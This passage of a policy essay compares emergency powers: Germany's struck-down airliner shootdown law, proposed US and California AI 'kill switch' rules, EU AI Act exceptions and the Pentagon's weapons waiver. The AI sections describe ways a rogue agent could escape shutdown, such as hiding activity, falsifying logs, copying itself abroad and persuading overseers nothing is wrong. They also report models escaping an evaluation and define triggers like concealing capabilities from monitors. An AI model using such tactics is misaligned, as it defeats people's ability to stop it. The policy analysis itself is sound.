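One ground concerned the armed forces. Germany's constitution allows the military to act inside the country only in circumstances it names. Article 35 lets soldiers help in natural disasters and especially grave accidents, but the Federal Constitutional Court held that it did not permit them to use specifically military weapons, so the federal parliament had no power to pass the provision under review. Two years earlier, Ackerman had called Article 35 "rather weak" and written that Germany had designed none of its emergency provisions with terrorism in mind.

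The other reason was the passengers' right to life and human dignity. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that a state that kills them uses their deaths as a means of saving people on the ground. This treats them as objects, although they are themselves victims who need the state's protection. Defenders of the law argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, but the judges answered that a life has the same protection however short the time it has left. They also rejected the idea that people accept this risk when they board as unrealistic.

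The argument from dignity did not protect attackers, who are responsible for the danger and can end it, so it still allowed a law on aircraft carrying only attackers or nobody. The ruling on military weapons removed the power to pass even that law.

The case also exposed a practical weakness in the trigger. Hirsch (2007), in *Schäubles Quasi-Krieg*, recalls that pilots told the judges that nobody outside an aircraft could be certain, in the short time available, whether hijackers had seized it. Burkhard Hirsch, a former politician who helped bring the case, was not a neutral witness, but a hypothetical example illustrates the difficulty. If attackers control one in every 1,000 aircraft that leave their course and stop answering the radio, a check that always detects an attack but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other aircraft would flag about eleven in every 1,000, ten of them harmless.

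Warnings would correct some of these errors, but a crew can fail to respond for innocent reasons. In August 2005, while the German case was pending, Greek fighter pilots intercepted an airliner that was not answering radio calls. Its crew had lost consciousness after the cabin lost pressure. The plane later ran out of fuel and crashed, killing everyone on board.

Parliament had written the power into law, so opponents could challenge it and judges could question pilots about it before anyone relied on it. A secret plan in the defence ministry would have escaped this scrutiny. A law allowing officials to shut down an AI system would invite similar challenges. The drawback for a government that thinks it needs the power is that early review may leave it without legal authority when the emergency comes.

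### What the defence minister said he would do

In September 2007, the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give the order anyway if there were no other way to protect people. He told the magazine Focus that "other rules apply" when there is a common danger or a threat to the democratic order. According to DW's *Breach of Constitution?* (2007), he wanted the constitution clarified, but the governing coalition could not agree on how. An amendment could have relaxed the limits on military weapons but not the guarantee of the passengers' dignity, because the German constitution forbids amendments that weaken that guarantee.

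A Bundestag paper quotes Jung as saying that he and the air force's leaders had decided that only pilots willing to carry out such an order should fly. The paper places this before or during the 2006 football World Cup, which began less than four months after the judgment.

The next day, DW reported that air force pilots were threatening to refuse. A spokesman for their union said they had the right to disobey illegal orders. The Mail & Guardian's *Minister ready to shoot down hijacked planes* (2007) described an emotional session of parliament and calls for Jung's resignation. Jung remained defence minister for another two years.

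Jung's statement is what Ackerman would expect of a politician facing an absolute ban. Yet Ackerman's remedy would not have helped. It limits how long a power lasts by requiring the legislature to vote on renewing it, but shooting down an airliner takes one irreversible decision within minutes. His treatment of torture fits the case better, because it relies on an absolute ban and on people in a position to resist its violation, who in Germany were the pilots.

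The pilots also complicate Posner and Vermeule's account. The judgment evidently did not change what Jung was prepared to say he would do, which supports their doubts about legal limits. But a minister needs a pilot to carry out the order. If he would give the order 90 percent of the time and pilots would obey it 90 percent of the time, the aircraft would be shot down in 81 percent of cases. If half the pilots refused because the order was illegal, that would fall to 45 percent, even though the minister was just as willing to give the order.

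Jung tried to close that gap by choosing willing pilots. Posner and Vermeule similarly advise employers to select workers who share the employer's aims. Selecting pilots who agreed with the minister made his threat more believable to a hijacker, but it didn't align his own aims with the public's or give passengers any reason to trust his judgment.

Jung was as open about his intentions as Gross would want, but he claimed that a different set of rules would apply instead of conceding that he would be breaking the law. By announcing his decision in advance and selecting crews for it, he also came close to creating a standing rule without parliament's approval. The court had deliberately left open how criminal law would treat someone who shot down an airliner despite the judgment. That preserved the uncertainty Gross values, but the pilot would have shared the risk of prosecution with the minister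 who made the choice.

No attack of this kind has happened in Germany since, so neither the law nor its removal by the court has been tested. Jung might have hesitated when faced with a real airliner, and pilots who objected in public might have obeyed. Nobody knows whether a minister with clear legal authority would have used it, or whether any hijacker took the law or Jung's remarks into account. His remarks show that an official can still say he is willing to act after losing the legal power to do so. They are weaker evidence of what he would have done, since he could make the promise without having to kill anyone.

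### What Germany has authorised since

The Federal Constitutional Court later relaxed its position on military weapons. In July 2012, its two senates ruled jointly that the armed forces could use them under Article 35 as a last resort in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. But when a disaster affected more than one state, the whole federal cabinet had to approve the deployment, even in urgent cases. In 2013, the court treated the challenge to section 14(3) as moot because that section was already void, but it struck down a separate provision of the act that let the defence minister decide alone when time was short.

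These rulings did not restore the power to shoot down an airliner with innocent people on board. They also made even a lawful response to a fast attack harder, because the cabinet must decide and may not be able to meet before the aircraft reaches its target. A safeguard against one minister's misjudgement can therefore make an emergency power unusable in the emergency it was meant for.

Parliament returned to the subject when reports of drones over critical infrastructure increased after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Soldiers helping the authorities against drones could not use weapons or similar means to stop the aircraft (Bundestag committee report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses*, 2026). On 26 February 2026, parliament voted to let the armed forces take direct action against drones, including shooting them down, according to Reuters' *Germany expands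 military powers to fight drones* (2026). The upper house let the law pass on 6 March (Bundesrat, *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2026).

A drone has no passengers, so the law avoids the objection that no constitutional amendment could have overcome in 2006. It is also less brittle than section 14(3), because soldiers who mistake a harmless drone for a threat will usually destroy only a machine, although falling debris can still kill people on the ground.

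## Government power to order an AI system shut down

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department in effect shut down two AI models without a law written for that purpose. It placed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5, restricting access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models.

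Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that the episode showed the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when or by what standard to use it. The order was also clumsy, because a restriction on foreigners cut off Americans too. Legislators have since proposed giving officials a power designed for AI, which would be a form of pre-authorisation.

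### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The text is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had a draft before that disclosure.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would update these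 definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from processing requests, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, matched to the severity and immediacy of the risk. A company might slow the system, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, or move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

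The secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
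- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance through audits or inspections, and the secretary would report to Congress.

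A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. A company that violated the emergency provisions could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability, the limit would be $2 million a day.

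### Gaps in the text

The fourth trigger is very broad. Read literally, it could cover a customer-service agent that keeps granting refunds its operator never wanted. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over refunds, but the secretary would still have authority to intervene in many ordinary malfunctions.

Yet the bill might not have applied to the incident that drew attention to it. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, points out that OpenAI's models broke out during an evaluation, while the emergency provisions generally concern behaviour outside structured testing. Lawyers could argue either way, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left, but doesn't define "other structured testing". A company would have good reason to raise the point while officials were trying to stop the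 system.

One of the models in that breach was also unreleased, so it had no outside customers and no revenue. If officials treated each model as a separate technology, even a released model might escape coverage in its first calendar year, because the company would have earned nothing from it the year before. The secretary could close this gap by rule, but someone would have to notice it before the emergency.

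Another provision excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting form. But a shutdown mechanism that fails during an emergency also has a technical defect, and the company could argue that it owes no fine if it repairs the mechanism within 30 days. That would weaken its incentive to find the defect before an emergency.

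The bill also does not say when an order expires. A company could win reconsideration or a court case, but the passage of time alone would never require the secretary to justify keeping the order in force.

### Proposals and powers elsewhere

Lieu told CNBC that he wanted Congress to pass the bill by the end of 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In late August it was still in committee, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Other proposals followed, including the AI Emergency Button Act and a set of recommendations in California. On 23 November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reported that none of the three current proposals for emergency shutdowns had become law.

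In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful AI models to maintain the means to shut them down promptly and fully. He changed course after the incidents of summer 2026. His executive order of 18 September asked officials and outside experts to study a kill switch but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

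The recommendations released on 18 November would give California authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The company would therefore get the first chance to act, but officials would need some way to tell refusal from delay.

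California's plan improves on the federal bill in two ways. It would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down, and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours. The federal bill allows 15 days for reporting, as California does now. The shorter deadline matters because the power to stop an escaped agent immediately is of little use if officials first learn of the escape two weeks late.

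The plan would also require companies to report more kinds of incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the state's existing law, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in theft or damage. A system could escape its developer's control without causing harm on that scale. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but Xavier Becerra will soon succeed Newsom, so others will decide what happens to the plan.

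The European Commission already has a comparable power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it may ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion, an amount the American bill's maximum fine would reach after 75 days. The Commission's procedure suits a dangerous product better than a sudden escape, because the Commission can first evaluate the model and hold a dialogue with the provider.

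China's disaster framework, which now extends to AI, has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. It focuses less on the shutdown itself and more on what agencies do before and after it. The American bill contains little about recovery, such as who decides whether a system is safe to restart.

### Clear authority and the risk of misuse

Supporters of the House bill warn that a shutdown might not work. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that leading developers can shut down a system that is out of control. Requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism would be useful even if the secretary never issued an order, because they could also use it themselves. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, adds that developers who can stop their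 agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets.

Clear authority would also have helped in June. A secretary who could order Anthropic to disable one capability would not have needed to restrict its users by nationality. A company that knows officials can act also has a reason to contain a problem itself, much as Lohmann's central banker adjusts policy to avoid being overruled.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The House bill answers the first question but leaves much of the other two to the secretary, who would consult only two other members of the same administration.

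Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic, so the risk of misuse is real. A secretary who could classify an ordinary malfunction as a loss of control would have a new way to apply that kind of pressure. Milder measures might be easier to abuse than a full shutdown, because slowing a company's main product by a third would attract much less attention than switching it off. The bill also exempts from freedom-of-information laws the nonpublic information that companies submit, so outsiders might not see the evidence behind an order.

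A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws on the COVID-19 pandemic to argue for limiting emergency powers before anyone uses them. Many state emergency laws define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any man-made threat to life or property. They may then let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or commandeer private property. During the pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, which in Cato's view made the reforms reactive and needlessly partisan.

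Cato would require objective, verifiable findings before a governor declares an AI emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Even an approved declaration would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need another vote and fresh evidence. The law would list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property.

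The House bill meets the last of these conditions fairly well, because its orders apply to particular companies and mostly to listed actions. It does worse on the others, because its trigger includes a vague category and requires no independent finding, and its orders don't expire or need approval from Congress.

A renewal vote suits a shutdown better than it suited Germany's law on hijacked airliners, because officials can usually restart an AI system. A legislature that meets a week later can still decide whether to keep the system off. But a week without it could be disastrous for a hospital that depended on it, and a vote would not help if officials failed to order a shutdown in time.

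### Finding the right switch

Under the House bill, officials could order a company to shut down an AI system but could not shut it down themselves. The power therefore depends on the company's cooperation, as DW observes, and on officials choosing the right company.

*AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes ways to intervene in an AI system at many levels, from the chips and buildings that run it to its software and network connections. Different organisations control different levels, and the one that can stop the system may not be its developer. An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator could block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator could cut power to one chip or to the whole site.

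The right intervention depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can restrict access or a network operator can block the criminal's address. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, different organisations may have to take several broader measures at once. Before giving an order, officials would have to find out where the incident was coming from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that mechanism and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that the intervention had worked.

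Shutting down an AI system in an emergency takes a lot of preparation. Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions, and their engineers know in advance which process to stop and where the valve is. Officials responding to a rogue AI agent may not know which process to stop or where it can be shut off.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise to the bluntest:

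| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
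| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, and shared data centres | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear legal authority |
| Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

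An AI system could cause several of these failures at once. It might falsify the logs its operator relies on, compromise the equipment that would carry out the order, or persuade the people in charge that nothing was wrong. Colgan and colleagues therefore treat a complete failure of the earlier steps as something a hostile system would try to cause, not as an unlikely coincidence.

The main scenario shows how the House bill could miss its target. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm sees only false logs. The model's original developer can't control the firm's version or the hardware that runs it.

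The secretary could order the developer to shut down the model on its own servers, but that would cut off innocent customers and leave the rogue copy running. The mid-sized firm probably wouldn't earn $500 million a year from the system, and it might not offer the system to anyone else, so the bill wouldn't cover it. The data centre could stop the agent by turning off the right machines, but the bill might not cover the data centre either.

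### Cutting the electricity

The Brown researchers conclude that if the United States needed to stop an AI system tomorrow by cutting its power, neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and legally. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Cutting off power from the grid would be at best a weak backstop.

The paper identifies five ways such an order could fail. One is that officials can't find the agent. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could hide in places that are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it. Legal and institutional uncertainty could delay officials even after they had found the right building. Backup power could then keep the building running, as it did when data centres lost their grid connection in two recent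 events the paper cites.

Many data centres can disconnect from the grid at almost the same time, as happened in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. A lightning strike caused a transmission line fault that lasted less than a tenth of a second. Protective equipment at dozens of data centres treated the voltage drop as a power cut and switched to backup supplies, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies. In early 2025, about 40 Virginia data centres that had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes switched to backup power at the same time, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Energy Central. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes a case near Washington where 3.1 gigawatts of demand disappeared in about 30 seconds.

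The operators of these sites designed them to keep running when grid power is cut, so an official would also have to block fuel deliveries to the backup generators. The machines would eventually stop, but an agent that is still online could use the remaining hours to copy itself elsewhere. The paper excludes agents that can move faster than officials can detect them and issue an order, because cutting power would probably not work against them at all.

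These events also show that suddenly losing several large data centres can endanger everyone else, because a grid can become unstable when supply and demand are out of balance. An official who didn't know which site held the agent and disconnected all the likely ones at once could cause a blackout without stopping the agent.

The online essay *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues for including electricity anyway, as an extra layer of monitoring and control that is imperfect but likely to fail for somewhat different reasons from controls on software or chips. Suppose a developer's shutdown fails 20 percent of the time and a power cut fails 70 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both will fail only 14 percent of the time. But a hostile agent that defeats the developer's shutdown by copying itself to several countries also defeats the power cut,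 which moves the figure towards 20 percent. The extra layer is most useful against systems that are dangerous but not very cunning, which are also the systems the Brown researchers consider.

### Whether an official would give the order

Even if Congress passed the bill and engineers made the switch work, the secretary would still have to decide to use it, probably before anyone was certain what was happening. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is rapidly coming to depend on AI for its core functions, and that efforts to guard against the risks are not keeping up. A shutdown that would inconvenience office workers today could interrupt water, power or medical care in a few years.

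A simple calculation shows how this affects the decision. Let *H* be the harm that a dangerous system will do if it keeps running, *D* the disruption from shutting it down, and *s* the chance that the shutdown works. The disruption happens whether or not the shutdown works, because innocent users lose the service even if a rogue copy survives elsewhere. An official who weighs only these things gives the order when the probability that the system is dangerous is greater than

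*D* / (*s* × *H*).

The table sets *H* at 100.

| Disruption (*D*) | Chance the shutdown works (*s*) | Probability of danger needed for an order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 100% | 20% |
| 20 | 50% | 40% |
| 40 | 50% | 80% |
| 60 | 50% | No probability is high enough |

Doubt that a shutdown order would work and dependence on the system reinforce each other. When disruption is 40 and a shutdown works half the time, the official needs to be 80 percent sure before ordering it. Waiting to become that sure gives the agent time to spread, which makes a shutdown less likely to work and raises the threshold again.

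Real officials have further reasons to hesitate. The public would see the cancelled operations and failed payments that followed a shutdown, but not the disaster it prevented. An official who expected to be blamed for the disruption and to get no credit for preventing the disaster would wait for more evidence than the table suggests.

Commerce's June order is the best evidence that officials will act. Commerce issued it quickly, based on a report about a way around a model's safeguards, although no disaster had happened. But both models were new, so few essential services could have come to depend on them, and officials may not have expected the order to cut off Americans. The order suggests that the threat is believable for a newly released model, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that hospitals have used for three years.

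A government that wants its threat to be believed should therefore worry at least as much about backups as about fines. In the table, reducing the disruption from 20 to 5 lowers the threshold more than making an unreliable shutdown work every time. Under the House bill, the secretary must consider requiring operations to move to a backup or an earlier version, but doesn't have to require it. Requiring such a move for critical services, with regular drills, would make a shutdown less harmful and the threat of one more believable. But an earlier version may share the fault that caused the emergency, so some services would need a way to work without the model.

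### How a doubtful developer would behave

Suppose that continuing to run a suspect system is worth 6 to its developer, and that a government order to shut it down would cause the developer a loss of 10 that stopping voluntarily would avoid, perhaps through damaged trust and a slower restart. The developer keeps the 6 if it continues until an order comes, so it will stop voluntarily only if it thinks the chance of an order is above 60 percent. A developer that expects officials to hesitate will continue, even if it agrees that the system may be dangerous.

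The fine matters only once the secretary has given an order. At $20 million a day, it would total $7.3 billion a year. A company that takes in more than that from the system could, in principle, pay the fine and keep running, but this would be reckless. The bill also lets the Attorney General ask a court to intervene, and few customers would stay with a company openly defying a safety order. Delay is a more plausible tactic, because the company must act only "as soon as practicable" and knows much more than the government about what is practicable.

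Doubt that the government would order a shutdown would also affect what companies do long before any emergency. A developer that doesn't expect an order has less reason to rehearse a shutdown, and its customers have less reason to pay for backups. Without rehearsals and backups, an order would be more disruptive, so officials would be less likely to give it. A developer could also protect itself from an order by becoming indispensable, much as the householders in Kydland and Prescott's example secure flood protection by building on a flood plain.

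A credible threat of shutdown gives a company a motive to describe an incident as a minor fault or a test, and officials will get most of their information about the incident from that company. Karnofsky raised the same problem with promises to pause. California's plan for independent testing would help, particularly if the state assigned the auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them.

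There is no direct evidence yet of how developers respond to a shutdown law, because the American proposals have not passed and the Commission's power is only months old. OpenAI and Anthropic paused work voluntarily in 2026, so an order would have added little in those cases. A shutdown power would matter more for a company that was short of money, close to overtaking its rivals, or convinced that the government was wrong about the danger. Such a company would study how likely officials were to use the power, and it would become more confident that they would not each time they let a serious incident pass.

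## Emergency exceptions that let AI be used without the usual checks

The shutdown bills would let officials stop an AI system that is already running. Other emergency rules, written as exceptions to restrictions on AI, let officials start using a system before it has passed the usual checks. The European Union's AI Act has two such exceptions, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons has one.

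### What Article 46 allows

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as ranking emergency calls or evaluating evidence in criminal cases. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the listed purposes, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

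Article 46, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems*, lets the national regulator that polices products on sale (the market surveillance authority) authorise a specific system before the assessment is complete. The regulator needs a justified request and exceptional reasons concerning public security, people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation covers one country and lasts for a limited period while the provider finishes the assessment, but Article 46 sets no maximum number of days.

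Police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without the regulator's authorisation if there is an urgent and exceptional reason of public security, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. They must request authorisation during the use or without undue delay afterwards. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results. According to the European Commission's *Recital 130*, these exceptions exist because rapid access to new technology may be crucial for health and safety.

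The regulator may authorise a system only if it concludes that the system meets the act's technical requirements. The exception therefore waives only the need for the provider to finish the assessment first. But the regulator may have to decide within days, without the evidence that a finished assessment would have given it.

### An exception in force before its rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties that Article 46 makes an exception to. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The EU cited delays in technical standards and national authorities. It didn't postpone Article 46, which is in a different part of the act, so the exception took effect 16 months before most of the duties did.

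The amendments also confirm an easier way to avoid the assessment. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new date, it may keep selling the same type and model without an assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until then, a city could use emergency-call software that first went on sale in November 2027 during floods without asking the regulator for an exception.

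### A flood in March 2028

Suppose a river floods a city in March 2028. The civil protection authority has software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, but the software first went on sale that year and its provider hasn't completed the assessment. Calls arrive much faster than staff can answer them, so the authority switches the software on and requests authorisation the next morning.

| Stage | What the authority must do | What it could lose | Who might notice misuse |
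|---|---|---|---|
| First night | Have an urgent reason that fits Article 46 | Nothing yet | Dispatchers and the provider |
| Next morning | Give the regulator its reasons | Staff time, and some reputation if the reasons are weak | The regulator |
| If the regulator refuses | Stop and discard the rankings | The software, and any further use of the rankings | The regulator |
| If the regulator agrees | Keep to the period allowed | The authorisation, if the Commission finds it unjustified | The Commission and other member states, which have 15 days to object |

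Discarding the results is a weak penalty because the boats have already gone out by the time the regulator refuses, so the authority has had nearly all the benefit of the software, whether or not its claim of urgency was justified. Discarding the rankings may even protect the authority, because a family whose call the software ranked last would need those rankings to find out why nobody came. The act's separate rules on keeping logs might preserve some of that evidence, but Article 46 makes no exception for evidence when it requires results to be discarded.

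The regulator also depends on the authority to report that it used the exception. Callers can't tell that software ranked them, and the provider has little reason to report its own customer. When police use the exception, the regulator doesn't have to share sensitive operational data with the Commission and other countries, so they have less information to review. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so there may be no fine.

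If the regulator had examined the software before the flood, it could have answered faster and with better information. But a civil protection authority with time to arrange that examination would also have had time to press the provider to finish the assessment.

### Live facial recognition and the 24-hour limit

The AI Act's ban on live facial recognition has a stricter exception. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban applies only when a system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. National law may still allow police to use such a system to look for particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in certain serious crimes.

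Police must normally obtain permission for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In urgent cases, according to the text reproduced by Prighter, they may begin first but must request permission without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs from that use. This procedure has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 amendments, which added new bans to Article 5, did not change it.

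The European Commission's *Recital 35* adds that police must keep an urgent use to the absolute minimum necessary and explain why they couldn't ask for permission earlier. This makes it harder to falsely claim urgency. For example, a police force that has known about a football final for months can't easily explain why it first asked on the day of the match.

The 24-hour deadline limits how long police may take to request authorisation, but not how long the court may take to answer. If police start scanning a railway station at 6 p.m. on Friday, submit their request at 5 p.m. on Saturday and receive a refusal at 10 a.m. on Monday, they will have scanned travellers for 64 hours.

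Deletion is a more serious penalty here than in the flood, because police want to keep an identification and act on it later. Suppose they value an identification at 10, and a court would refuse permission for 80 percent of unjustified uses. The expected penalty for an unjustified use is then 8 if police always ask for permission, but 2.4 if they report only 30 percent of such uses. The penalty is even smaller if officers remember the suspect's name after deleting the match.

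Police must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use, and the Commission publishes annual reports based on national totals. A use that police never disclose would not appear in the notifications or the reports.

Police who can wait to search a recording may seldom need the emergency exception. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) contrasts live systems with retrospective ones, which search recordings. The act doesn't ban retrospective systems. It will require police to seek authorisation within 48 hours for many such searches, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027. To prevent evasion, the act treats identification after a short delay as real-time.

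### The Pentagon's waiver for urgent military need

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Some of these weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

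Many weapons never need the waiver because the directive exempts non-lethal autonomous systems and those that defend bases and ships. Some of these defensive systems have existed for decades. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that other reviews already make the exempt systems safe enough, and calls the requirements for the remaining weapons common sense.

Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. Public evidence doesn't show whether anyone has used it. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or any that did had received a waiver. In the first case, the rule would never have restricted anything, and in the second, the exception would have replaced it.

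The waiver is less constrained than the European exceptions. No court or outside regulator judges the urgency, and an attack cannot be undone afterwards. The deputy secretary must take personal responsibility, which might deter a careless request. An amendment to military law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the department to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any waiver and give its rationale and expected duration. The notice could include a classified annex, so the public might still learn little.

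Outsiders might also struggle to notice if a waived weapon performed badly. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Those guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, and ten projects are a small sample. Still, a department can't know when to withdraw a waiver if it doesn't monitor the system.

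### Changing the rule instead of using the exception

The government can also rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. An annual review could keep the policy current, but it also gives officials a yearly chance to remove a requirement they would otherwise have to waive.

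The policy may be moving toward greater autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine. The revised doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, and suggests that future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

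ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September to speed up the approval of defences against drones. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Approvers are to issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

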